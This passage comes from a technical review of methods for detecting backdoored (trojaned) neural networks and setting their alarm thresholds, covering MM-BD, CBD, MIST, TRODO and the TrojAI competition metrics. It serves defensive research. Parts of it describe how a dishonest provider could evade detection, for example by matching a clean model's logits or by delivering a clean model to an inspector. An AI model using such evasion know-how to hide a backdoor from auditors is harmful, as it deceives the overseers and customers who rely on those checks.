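| GTSRB | 43 | 30 | 33% | 17% | 33% | 10% |
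| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30 | 47% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10 | 70% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers kept MM-BD at the 0.05 level throughout but adjusted some of the other detectors' thresholds for best performance. They also gave Neural Cleanse at most ten images per class, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues had used the full training set. The Neural Cleanse column is therefore not a fair test of the cut-off of 2.

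The fifth column is more surprising, because Xiang and colleagues' method flagged seven of 30 clean networks here, after flagging none of 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks in its original tests. Three of the researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause. The networks differed in architecture (ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-20) and in training. Evidently, a p-value from a network's own classes can be unreliable in a new setting too. On TinyImageNet, the method raised no false alarms but also detected none of the backdoored networks.

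For the triggers in the main comparison, MM-BD detected between 73% and 100% of the backdoored networks and correctly identified the attacker's target class. On CIFAR-10, it raised false alarms on four of 30 clean networks. This is above the intended rate of 5%, but the excess could be due to chance. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of four or more false alarms would be 6%.

A further test on CIFAR-10 shows how the significance level relates to the measured rates.

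| Significance level | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that a defender can choose a stricter level and lose only a moderate number of detections. But the level then no longer matches the false positive rate. To get a false positive rate of 5%, a defender would have to choose a level between 0.005 and 0.01, and could only learn this by testing clean networks.

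### One odd class among many ordinary ones

These p-values are meaningful only if the network has enough classes to show what is normal. With ten classes, MM-BD fits its null distribution to nine numbers and then uses it to judge a value far out in the tail. A review printed with the paper lists the high false positive rate on datasets with few classes as a concern. The pairwise method has 81 values, but pairs that share a class are related, so the values carry less information than 81 independent ones.

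Most classes must also be free of the backdoor. If every class is a target, the network has no clean classes for comparison, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed". The maximum margin can still distinguish such networks from clean ones. When they compared the margins of ten such networks and ten clean ones, they got a partial AUC of 0.247 for false positive rates below 0.25, where a perfect ranking would give 0.25. A defender could use this ranking only with a threshold that comes from outside the inspected network.

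Finally, the classes must be comparable. A clean network can be overconfident about a class that has far more training examples than the others, and MM-BD then wrongly flags that class as the attacker's target. In one test, Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 class except "truck" 1,000 examples and increased the number of truck examples. MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it became severe. They suspect that uneven class sizes also explain the false alarms on GTSRB, which has more than four times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

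Similar classes can also mislead the pairwise method, because a small change to the pixels is enough to turn one into the other, which looks like a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues propose a correction for pairs that the network already confuses, but note that two classes can be similar without being confused often. On networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, MM-BD flagged two of ten clean models and detected seven of ten backdoored ones. Earlier work had found that even clean point-cloud networks tend to have patterns that act like triggers. On networks that classify spoken commands, MM-BD was correct for all 20.

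A tiny p-value does not prove that there is a backdoor, because it measures how unusual a class is, whatever the cause. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a clean network with an extra term that rewarded a large margin for one class. The network had normal accuracy and no trigger, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. They consider it unlikely that an honest developer would train a network this way.

### Later tests

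Other researchers have had mixed results with these detectors. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested how often a detector picks out the attacker's class in a backdoored network, which requires no threshold. MM-BD was right 80.0% of the time and Neural Cleanse 35.1%. On GTSRB, MM-BD's rate fell to between 0% and 50%, depending on the architecture. When a detector picks the wrong class, a better significance level can't correct that error.

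Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD on ImageNet networks of eight architectures and found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.94. For three architectures the AUC was close to 0.5, so no threshold could have separated trojaned networks from clean ones well.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that when backdoors are harder to detect, several detectors miss many more of them than their original papers suggest. It also extends MM-BD to use some clean images, and this version had the best overall combination of detection and false positive rates in the paper's experiments.

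*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also compares classes with one another but takes its threshold from other models. For each class, the detector creates an artificial set of internal features that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, and records how much probability the network gives to every other class. A class is suspect if it receives unusually high probability from the features created for other classes. The raw score is the highest class average minus the upper quartile, divided by the interquartile range.

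A low score can also be a warning sign. Some classes, like cats and dogs, are naturally similar and already stand out in a clean network. A weak backdoor can add a second unusual class, which widens the spread and lowers the score. In one example, a clean network scored 0.96 and two backdoored ones scored 3.68 and 0.40. Fu and colleagues therefore measure the distance from a typical clean score, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. These constants rely on knowledge of other networks.

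To set the final threshold, Fu and colleagues took 30% of their clean and backdoored networks in each setting and chose the lowest value that flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. They tested the detector on the remaining networks. For triggers blended into the whole image, it detected 99% of the backdoored GTSRB networks but only 73% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, with a false positive rate of 4% on both. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because an outlier is easier to recognise among GTSRB's 43 classes than among CIFAR-10's ten.

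They set thresholds for Neural Cleanse in the same way. Against ordinary patch triggers, it detected 75% to 100% of backdoored networks on four datasets and flagged no clean ones. ABS, also with thresholds from other models, detected 37% to 71% at false positive rates of 4% to 5%. Neural Cleanse's trigger sizes can therefore separate clean and backdoored networks well in the case it was designed for, if the defender has similar networks of known status to set the threshold with.

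## Thresholds set from reference models: conformal prediction, model distances and spectral tests

A defender who has clean models like the inspected one can set a threshold by ranking their scores, without fitting a distribution to them. Suppose the defender scores 19 clean reference models and then the inspected model. If the inspected model is also clean and was trained in the same way, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. A rule that flags a model only when it outscores all 19 therefore gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

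### From a place in the ranking to a p-value

This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, a method that judges a new case by its rank among known ones. The known cases form the calibration set. With n clean reference models in it, the p-value of the inspected model is

p = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If two of the 19 reference models score higher than the inspected one, p = 3/20 = 0.15. The defender flags the model if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05. Leaving ties aside, a clean model is equally likely to get each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level. Unlike MM-BD's p-values, these do not require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

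The drawback is that p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), even for a model that scores far above all n reference models. A 5% test therefore needs at least 19 clean reference models. With 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 5.3%, so the test can never flag a model. A 1% test needs at least 99 reference models, and a 0.1% test needs at least 999.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. With 19 reference models the threshold is the highest of their scores, and in an unlucky draw that score is low. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds q is (1 − q)¹⁹, which equals 5% when q is about 15%. One defender in 20 therefore ends up with a false positive rate above 15%. (The 3/n bound comes from the same arithmetic.)

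### Exchangeability

The ranking argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among the models would not change their joint probability. Scores from twenty clean networks that differ only in their random seeds meet this condition, but they generally stop meeting it when we add the score of a network that somebody else trained for longer or on more data.

In the constructed example with a small shift, clean reference models have scores distributed as N(−2, 1), and clean inspected models have scores distributed as N(0, 1). The 5% test flags about 56% of the clean inspected models with 19 reference models and about 64% with 999. Adding reference models from the same shifted distribution makes the threshold more precise, but it remains too low for the inspected models.

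A shift in the opposite direction does less harm to the guarantee. If clean inspected models tend to score lower than the reference models, the false-alarm rate falls below the chosen level, although the detector also misses more backdoors. One detector relies on clean models scoring lower in this way.

### Scoring a network by its response to noise

Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD* (2023), present what they call the first certified backdoor detector. (Xiang had earlier led the work on the pairwise method.) Their detector, also called CBD, takes one correctly classified image from each of the K classes and adds random noise to it 1,024 times. It records how often the noisy copies of each image land in each class, averages these shares over the K images, and uses the largest average as the score:

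s = max over c of (1/K) × Σₖ P(f(xₖ + noise) = c)

The researchers call this the local dominant probability. If the noise never changes a prediction, every class receives 1/K, the lowest possible score. A trigger that still works under noise enlarges the region the network assigns to the attacker's class, so noisy copies of ordinary images fall into that region more often. Suppose a four-class network assigns to the attacker's class 40% of the noisy copies of the other three classes' images and all the noisy copies of that class's own image. The score is then (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55, compared with a minimum of 0.25.

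Clean networks can also score well above the minimum, because the defender increases the noise until the clean shadow models recognise the right class in fewer than 10% of the noisy copies. In one test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with ten classes, clean networks averaged about 0.44, while the minimum was 0.1. The defender therefore can't tell much from a score of 0.55 without knowing how clean networks for the same task score.

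The defender trains clean shadow models with the inspected model's architecture and uses their scores as the calibration set. The main experiments used 100 shadow models for each of three datasets and 50 for TinyImageNet. The defender had only 5,000 images for each of the first three datasets, so the shadow models were less well trained than the inspected ones, as in MNTD.

This mismatch made MNTD's threshold far too low, but here it tends to make the threshold too high. A network that has seen little data is less stable under noise and more likely to assign many noisy copies to the same class, so shadow models tend to score higher than well-trained clean networks. Xiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-class case, that moving the decision boundary further from its best position in a given direction raises the expected score. They also found that shadow models generally scored higher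 than clean inspected models on each of the four datasets.

Their bound on the false positive rate requires only this one-sided relation. The bound no longer holds if some clean inspected models score higher than the shadow models, as a badly trained network might. The researchers tested one possible cause of higher scores, uneven class sizes, which can make MM-BD flag clean networks. They trained 20 clean SVHN networks on balanced data and 20 with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average scores were 0.445 and 0.429 respectively, a difference well within what chance could produce.

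They also tested the bound under conditions where it should hold exactly. From 300 shadow models for traffic signs (GTSRB), they repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 as a calibration set and measured the false positive rate on the rest. Over 500 draws for each setting, the rates stayed within the predicted distribution. This confirms the mathematics for models from the same batch, but does not show whether a model from another source would have similar scores.

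### Setting aside the highest shadow models

A few badly trained shadow models can have very high scores, which push the threshold up and hide real backdoors. Xiang and colleagues therefore let the defender treat the m highest scores as outliers. The p-value then compares the inspected model with the remaining N − m of the N shadow models.

With this adjustment, the 5% level no longer corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate. With 100 shadow models and m = 20, the detector flags any model that scores above the 76th-lowest shadow model. If clean inspected models scored like the shadow models, 25 of the 101 possible ranks would produce a false alarm, a rate of 24.8%. The table compares expected rates like this one with measured rates. The last column averages over three trigger types and three datasets, with 20 backdoored models for each combination.

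| Shadow models set aside | Expected false positive rate if scores matched | Measured, GTSRB | Measured, SVHN | Measured, CIFAR-10 | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

The first row is 5.9% because the detector's formula omits the 1 in the numerator of the usual p-value. A model that outscores every shadow model therefore gets p = 0, so the detector can flag models even when the calibration set is too small for an ordinary 5% test. The paper reports results with ten shadow models, two of them set aside. If clean models' scores followed the same distribution as the shadow models' scores, that test would flag a clean model at three of the 11 possible ranks, a false alarm rate of 27%.

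On CIFAR-10, a detector with a stated significance level of 5% flagged a quarter of the clean models. The adjustment would produce about that rate if shadow and inspected models scored alike, so the safety margin expected from poor training was missing. The margin was present on the other two datasets. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 clean models per dataset. If the true rate were near 25%, the chance of no false alarms among 20 models would be well under 1%.

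On CIFAR-10, a better threshold for the same score reduced the false positive rate from 25% to 5%, while the average detection rate for backdoored models fell from 78% to 73%. The researchers set this threshold using labels that a defender would not have.

The appendix to *CBD* suggests choosing m by setting aside every shadow model that lies more than 1.645 estimated standard deviations above the median. On CIFAR-10 this would remove one model in 100, which gives an expected false positive rate of about 7%. On GTSRB it would remove 16.

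The right number to set aside also depends on how poor the shadow models are. When the researchers trained them on only 100 images per class and again set aside 20, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 25% to zero, but the share of small-patch backdoors detected also fell, from 75% to 35%. Setting aside 40 raised detection to 60%, with a false positive rate of 5%. If the shadow models' scores had matched those of the clean models, setting aside 40 would have flagged 44% of clean models. The actual rate was lower because two errors happened to offset each other: the calibration set scored too high, and the adjustment lowered the threshold.

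### What the certificate guarantees

The certificate has a second part, which says when the detector is certain to catch a backdoor. Let S be the threshold on the score and σ the strength of the noise. Let Δ be the trigger's size, measured as the length of the change it makes to an image's pixel values, and let π be the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that still go to the attacker's class, over the K images. Detection is guaranteed if

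Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

With σ = 1 and π = 0.98, a threshold of 0.5 guarantees detection of any trigger smaller than 2.05. At a threshold of 0.8, the limit drops to 1.21. Poor shadow models raise S, so detection is guaranteed for fewer triggers.

This guarantee holds for any threshold the defender uses and, unlike the bound on false positives, does not require the shadow models to resemble the inspected one. Without the trigger, the defender can't check whether a particular model meets the condition, but passing the test rules out backdoors with a small, noise-resistant trigger.

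For random triggers no larger than 0.75, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, 84% on SVHN and 40% on TinyImageNet. These are the best results over the noise strengths and values of m the researchers tried. Larger triggers are harder to cover. On GTSRB, the detector caught 75% to 90% of the networks with a patch trigger but could guarantee detection for only 5% to 15%. Some subtle triggers that vary from image to image, such as the slight warping in the WaNet attack, stop working under noise, and the detector does not find them.

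A calibration set for traffic signs took about an hour on one graphics card, at 39 seconds per shadow model. For TinyImageNet, each shadow model took 41 minutes. At that rate, the 19 models needed for an ordinary 5% test would take about 13 hours, and the 999 needed for a 0.1% test would take about four weeks.

### Ordering a model as a mystery shopper

Reference models most reliably resemble the inspected model when the inspector decides how both are trained. In the scenario described by Berta and colleagues, a consumer protection authority can do this because it orders the model as a customer. It specifies the dataset, architecture and training settings, then uses the same specifications to train a pool of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models on its own machines.

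The clean models in the pool differ in their random seeds, so they show how much variation between training runs is normal. The authority needs this baseline because it can't train one clean model and check whether the provider's weights are identical. Parallel computation and rounding make training hard to reproduce exactly, and a dishonest provider can use that variation to explain away differences caused by a backdoor.

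The study uses semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a whole category of natural images unrelated to the task rather than by a fixed pattern. For example, a network that sorts animals and vehicles might learn to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. To plant a backdoor, the researchers added images from an unrelated category to one class of the training data. They did the same for the pool's backdoored models, but assumed the authority did not know which category the provider would use.

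To compare two networks, the authority runs both on the same images and measures the angle between their two lists of logits for each image:

distance for one image = 1 − cos(angle between the logits)

The researchers tried several ways of combining the distances for individual images into one number and chose their standard deviation. The inspected model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool. The angle ignores the magnitude of the two lists of logits, so further training that scales up all of a network's logits does not by itself raise its score.

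### Choosing a threshold with Youden's J

The authority knows which of its own models are backdoored, so it can try every threshold on them. It picks the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a difference known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags clean and backdoored models at the same rate. Suppose the pool has four clean models, with scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.22, and four backdoored ones, with scores of 0.19, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.41.

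| Threshold between | True positive rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 and 0.15 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 and 0.19 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.19 and 0.22 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 and 0.30 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 and 0.34 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |

Two ranges tie for the highest J. The researchers set the threshold at the midpoint of the range and break ties by choosing the higher midpoint, which here is 0.26. A provider whose model scored 0.24 would pass at that threshold but fail at 0.17, the midpoint of the other range.

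J gives the two error rates equal weight. That suits an authority that expects half of all providers to be dishonest and considers both mistakes equally bad. If only one provider in 1,000 plants a backdoor, the threshold with the highest J minimizes expected harm only when missing a backdoor is 999 times as harmful as accusing an honest provider. Berta and colleagues note that an authority could use another criterion to choose its threshold. With 14 clean models, though, the smallest nonzero false positive rate it can measure is 7%.

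### How well the pool works

To test the method, the researchers inspected each of the 28 models in turn, using the other 27 to set the threshold. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the best J was 0.86, which means 26 correct verdicts out of 28. It rose to 1.00 when all the models had adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause errors. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the best J was 0.86 with ordinary training and 1.00 with mild adversarial training. The authority can ask for adversarial training in its order.

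The researchers calculate that a perfect J of 1.00 on 28 models is compatible with a true value as low as 0.80. Finding no false alarms among the 14 clean models is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 19%.

A provider who knows the method can try to defeat it by first training a clean model and then training the backdoored one to give similar logits on ordinary images, which keeps the distance small. The researchers tested the authority on 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, and 15 of the backdoored models were disguised this way. With a pool of 28 models, J was only 0.39 on ordinary test images. It rose to 0.68 when the authority generated images that activate a class strongly but look unlike its usual members. For a network with the fruit-and-vegetable backdoor, these images looked like fruit. Enlarging the pool to 180 models raised J only to 0.72, which corresponds to 43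 correct verdicts out of 50.

The special images did not always work best. On a face dataset with 100 identities, they gave a J of 0.07, while the training images gave 0.71. The authority can find this out from its own pool before ordering anything.

Control over the training task makes an honest provider's model another run of the same training procedure, which brings the pool close to the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires. With 14 clean models, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/15, or 6.7%, so five more would allow a test at the 5% level without any backdoored models. The midpoint rule requires backdoored models, so the authority has to guess which backdoors a dishonest provider would plant.

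The match depends on the provider following the instructions. A provider who saves money by training for fewer epochs may fail the test without having planted a backdoor. Berta and colleagues reply that undertraining also harms customers, so catching it is not necessarily a flaw in the test. Even so, the verdict "backdoored" can be wrong when the provider has cheated in some other way.

Setting the threshold takes an estimated 100 times as much computation as training a single model, because the pool has 28 models and adversarial training is slow. The authority does this once and can reuse the threshold for other providers as long as the task stays secret. The method doesn't work for someone who has a finished model and doesn't know how it was trained, or for services that train on the provider's private data. A provider who suspects an inspection can also deliver a clean model and save the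 backdoor for real customers.

### MIST and fifteen clean updates

Like the authority, a company that updates its own model knows the starting point. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes a trusted model on new data it can't fully check. The paper's detector, MIST, tests whether the update changed the model more than a clean update would have.

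MIST measures how much an update changes the network internally. It takes all the clean test images that a model assigns to one class and collects the values that the neurons of the last convolutional layer compute before their final nonlinear step. A histogram of these values is the model's spectrum for that class. The distance between the spectra before and after the update measures the change for that class, so a ten-class network has ten distances.

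To learn what is normal, the defender simulates clean updates. The defender splits the trusted training data in half, trains a model on one half, fine-tunes it on the other and records the distances. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times for each dataset. They then scored a new update by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the 15 simulated ones:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new list of distances, μ is the average list, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the distances vary, individually and together. For a single class, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the new distance and the average.

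If the distances for clean updates follow a normal distribution with known μ and Σ, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at the 0.999 quantile of this chi-squared distribution, which is 29.6 for ten classes, so in theory one clean update in 1,000 exceeds the threshold.

### A nominal rate of 0.1%

With 15 simulated updates, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/16, or about 6%, so counting alone can't support a rate of 0.1%. MIST gets its much smaller figure by assuming a shape for the distribution and extrapolating far beyond the 15 updates.

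Estimating μ and Σ adds another problem, because a covariance matrix for ten classes has 55 separate entries and the defender has only 15 updates to estimate them from. If the defender used the ordinary sample covariance, D² for a clean update would follow a rescaled F distribution, and more than half of clean updates would exceed 29.6 even if the distances were perfectly normal. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, the sample covariance matrix could not be inverted. Pasini and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. Shrinkage makes D² more stable, but the chi-squared distribution no longer gives its exact false positive rate.

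The tests covered eight attacks on four datasets, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each combination. Pasini and colleagues report AUCs for the spectral distances and full counts of right and wrong verdicts for MIST. The table shows some of the combinations, first with a single update and then with an extra clean update before the tested one.

| Dataset and attack | AUC, one update | Backdoored flagged, one update | Clean flagged, one update | Backdoored flagged, extra update | Clean flagged, extra update |
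|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, all eight attacks | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| SVHN, SSBA | 0.99 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 0.96 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA, WaNet | 0.84 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA, Input-Aware | 0.75 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

(For the extra update, the printed table has its column headings in the wrong order. These figures follow the only order that fits the reported accuracies.)

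The AUC is a poor guide to MIST's verdicts here. On CelebA's face images, MIST detected more backdoored models for the attack with an AUC of 0.75 than for the one with 0.84. However, the groups of ten models are small, and MIST bases its verdicts on D², while the AUCs describe the distances before that step.

After one update, MIST raised no false alarms. For each dataset, the number of clean models is the same for every attack, which suggests that the same ten models were reused for all eight attacks. If so, MIST was tested on 40 different clean models across the datasets. Zero false alarms among 40 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 7%, about 70 times the nominal rate.

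With the extra update, MIST flagged six of the 40 clean models, or 15%. If the true false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of six or more would be about four in a trillion. The reference distances come from models one update away from their starting point, and the inspected models had drifted further. Average accuracy fell only from 95% to 89%, but at a 15% false positive rate, a company that updates its model every month would get nearly two false alarms a year.

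Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the reference distances when new clean data becomes available. That should help if the drift causes the false alarms, though the company would have to simulate its real updates closely, including the amount of data and the training time.

Their comparison also adds to the evidence that Neural Cleanse raises more false alarms as the number of classes grows. The method flagged seven of ten clean networks on GTSRB, but one to three of ten on the other datasets, which have eight or ten classes.

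### A threshold from a single clean model

In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use just one reference model. Their detector, TRODO, slightly alters images that belong to none of the network's classes to make the network more confident about them. The score is the average rise in confidence, which tends to be larger in a backdoored network.

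To set the threshold, they measure the rise for individual images in one clean network, transform the values and fit a normal distribution to them. They choose the threshold so that the largest of 50 such values would stay below it 95% of the time, which puts it about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

The 95% refers to variation among images within one network. The false positive rate depends on how clean networks differ from each other, which can't be estimated from a single network. With one reference network (n = 1), the smallest possible conformal p-value is one half. The threshold may still work well, but its error rates have to be measured on other models.

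In those tests, TRODO correctly classified an average of 90.7% of networks when every backdoor had a single target class, and 79.4% when the defender had no clean training images. Half of the networks were clean, but the averages do not separate false alarms from missed backdoors. Accuracy also depended on the images used to set up the detector. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 96.8% with photographs of similar objects and 78.7% with pictures of clothing. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that each new architecture needs its own clean network and its own settings.

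*DISTIL* (2025) uses no reference models when it inspects a network. It reconstructs possible triggers with an image-generating diffusion model and measures how strongly the best one moves images from one class to another. It flags the network if that strength reaches a threshold, which is the same for every network unless the defender changes it.

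## TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge: how competitions scored detectors

Researchers usually test a detector on networks they already know to be trojaned or clean. In a competition, the organisers train the networks and keep the test labels secret, so entrants cannot tune their thresholds to fit them. TrojAI, a US research programme, and the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 both compared backdoor detectors this way. TrojAI first scored the probability that a detector gave to each network, and later mainly scored how well the detector ranked trojaned networks above clean ones. The Trojan Detection Challenge scored only the ranking.

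### Training, test and holdout models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme's testers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from reading traffic signs to recognising malware.

The programme ran in rounds, each with new networks, which the testers usually split into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set with its labels so that teams could build and adjust their detectors. The test set stayed on NIST's machines, so teams could not examine its networks by hand. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which ran on those machines without an internet connection, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Because a team could submit about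 twice a day and keep whatever changes improved its score, the testers used the holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

For each network, the detector had to give a probability between 0 and 1 that the network was backdoored. If these probabilities are accurate and missing a backdoor is c times as harmful as rejecting a clean network, a buyer minimizes expected harm by rejecting any network with a probability above 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 0.1 if missing a backdoor is nine times as harmful.

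The buyer would still have to correct for the base rate, because about half of TrojAI's networks were backdoored. With that base rate, a probability of 0.9 means the evidence favors a backdoor by nine to one. If only one network in 1,000 is backdoored, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

### What a wrong probability costs

TrojAI's main metric at first was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a network the probability p, its loss on that network is

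−ln p if the network is backdoored, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

The cross-entropy is the average loss over all the networks, and lower is better. The table shows the loss on a clean network.

| Probability given to a clean network | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 |
| 0.999 | 6.908 |
| 1 | infinite |

At a threshold of 0.5, answers of 0.9 and 0.999 on a clean network are both false alarms, but the second adds three times as much cross-entropy loss. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores ln 2 ≈ 0.693 without looking at any network. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) gives the programme's goal as half of that, about 0.347. A single answer of 0.999 on a clean network adds about as much loss as that goal allows for 20 networks combined.

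A detector might classify 90 of 100 networks correctly, with equal accuracy on clean and backdoored ones. If it always answers 0.001 or 0.999, its ten mistakes add up to a loss of 69.1, and its cross-entropy, the average loss over all 100 networks, is 0.692, about the same as for a constant answer of 0.5. If the team changes the answers to 0.1 and 0.9, the verdicts and the AUC stay the same, but the loss is 23.0 from the mistakes and 9.5 from the correct answers, so the cross-entropy falls to 0.325, which meets the goal.

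Limiting probabilities in this way is called clipping. This detector is wrong 10% of the time, so its best limits are 0.1 and 0.9. A team therefore has to know its detector's error rate to choose the limits well. Even with the best limits, a detector that gives only two possible answers must be right about 89% of the time to reach 0.347.

### Why the programme changed its metric

Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were reasonably accurate but badly calibrated. Their probabilities were often on the right side of 0.5, but cross-entropy penalised them for being too far from 0 or 1, or for the occasional confident mistake. Teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and quickly learned to clip them. In the third round, some detectors output only 0.1 or 0.9 for the test networks. The programme eventually made AUC its primary metric so that teams could concentrate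 on telling backdoored networks from clean ones.

The report adds that cross-entropy can rank a less accurate detector above a more accurate one. For example, a detector that is right 80% of the time and answers 0.2 or 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.50, much better than that of the 90% detector that answers 0.001 or 0.999. These are good reasons for a research programme, because clipping finds no additional backdoors, and a team that had discovered a better signal could have lost to one that had only adjusted its output.

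However, the complaint about answers on the right side of 0.5 supports measuring accuracy at 0.5, and AUC ignores that threshold as well. Accuracy would have ended the rewards for clipping while still testing whether a detector could classify an individual network as trojaned or clean. After the change to AUC, a team could submit any numbers as long as they ranked trojaned networks above clean ones.

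The constructed example from earlier shows that cross-entropy can reveal a uniform shift in scores that AUC can't. Clean shadow models score N(−2, 1) and backdoored ones N(2, 1), and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−4s)) turns a score s into the correct probability that a model is backdoored. The cross-entropy is about 0.06. If all the inspected models score 8 points higher, the formula gives nearly every clean model a probability indistinguishable from 1, and the average loss on clean models is 24. The cross-entropy rises to about 12, while the AUC stays at 0.998.

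Cross-entropy stayed on the leaderboard alongside AUC, and the programme's analysts continued to use it. For a later study of which network properties make detection harder, they required detectors to have an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, to exclude those that did well on only one measure.

### The same AUC with different probabilities

Reese and colleagues report both metrics for one team's detector in rounds 12 to 18, and the results show how far the two can diverge. The detector calculates statistics of a network's weights, such as averages, norms and singular values, and passes them to a classifier trained on the round's training networks.

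| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In round 18, the detector ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. At least 0.28 of the loss therefore came from the probabilities and not from the ranking. The report explains that the detector occasionally misclassifies a network with high confidence, so a buyer who relied on one of its confident answers could be badly misled.

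Rounds 15 and 16 have the same AUC, 0.95, but cross-entropies of 0.09 and 0.23. The higher value in round 16 could reflect worse calibration, a different spread of ranking errors over the networks, or both. If the scores were normal with equal spread and the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, an AUC of 0.95 would give a cross-entropy of about 0.29, higher than in either round. The 0.09 is close to the lowest value possible with that AUC on a balanced set. It would require nearly all the ranking errors to come from a few networks, as would happen if one in every 20 backdoored networks scored just below all the clean ones.

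*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also reports both AUC and cross-entropy. Its detector selects up to 1,000 weights that best distinguish clean from backdoored training networks and combines them in a logistic regression, which outputs a probability. On round 16 it had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, no better than giving every model a probability of 0.5. On round 15 it had a better cross-entropy than the best competing entry (0.25 versus 0.34) but a worse AUC (0.97 versus 0.99).

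Round 13 was harder because its test networks differed from its training networks and had different triggers. The main version of the detector had an AUC of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of 1.14. Another version, which did not subtract the weights of a common starting model, had an AUC of 0.55 and a cross-entropy of 0.71. Neither version ranked the networks much better than chance, but the second mostly gave probabilities that reflected this, while the first was often confidently wrong. This difference matters a lot to someone who must accept or reject a single network.

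Huster and colleagues tuned their detector for low cross-entropy on networks held out from the training set, repeating the split 30 times. This procedure can only prepare a detector for networks similar to those in the training set. It worked on round 11, where the main version of the detector reached an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.10.

### How many models does calibration take?

Huster and Ekwedike measured how many labelled networks a detector needs before its probabilities become useful. Their detector, TOP, takes an image and finds a small change that makes the inspected network misclassify it. It then adds the same change to other images. In a backdoored network, the change often resembles the trigger and therefore works on many images, mostly by moving them into the attacker's class. With n images, the score is

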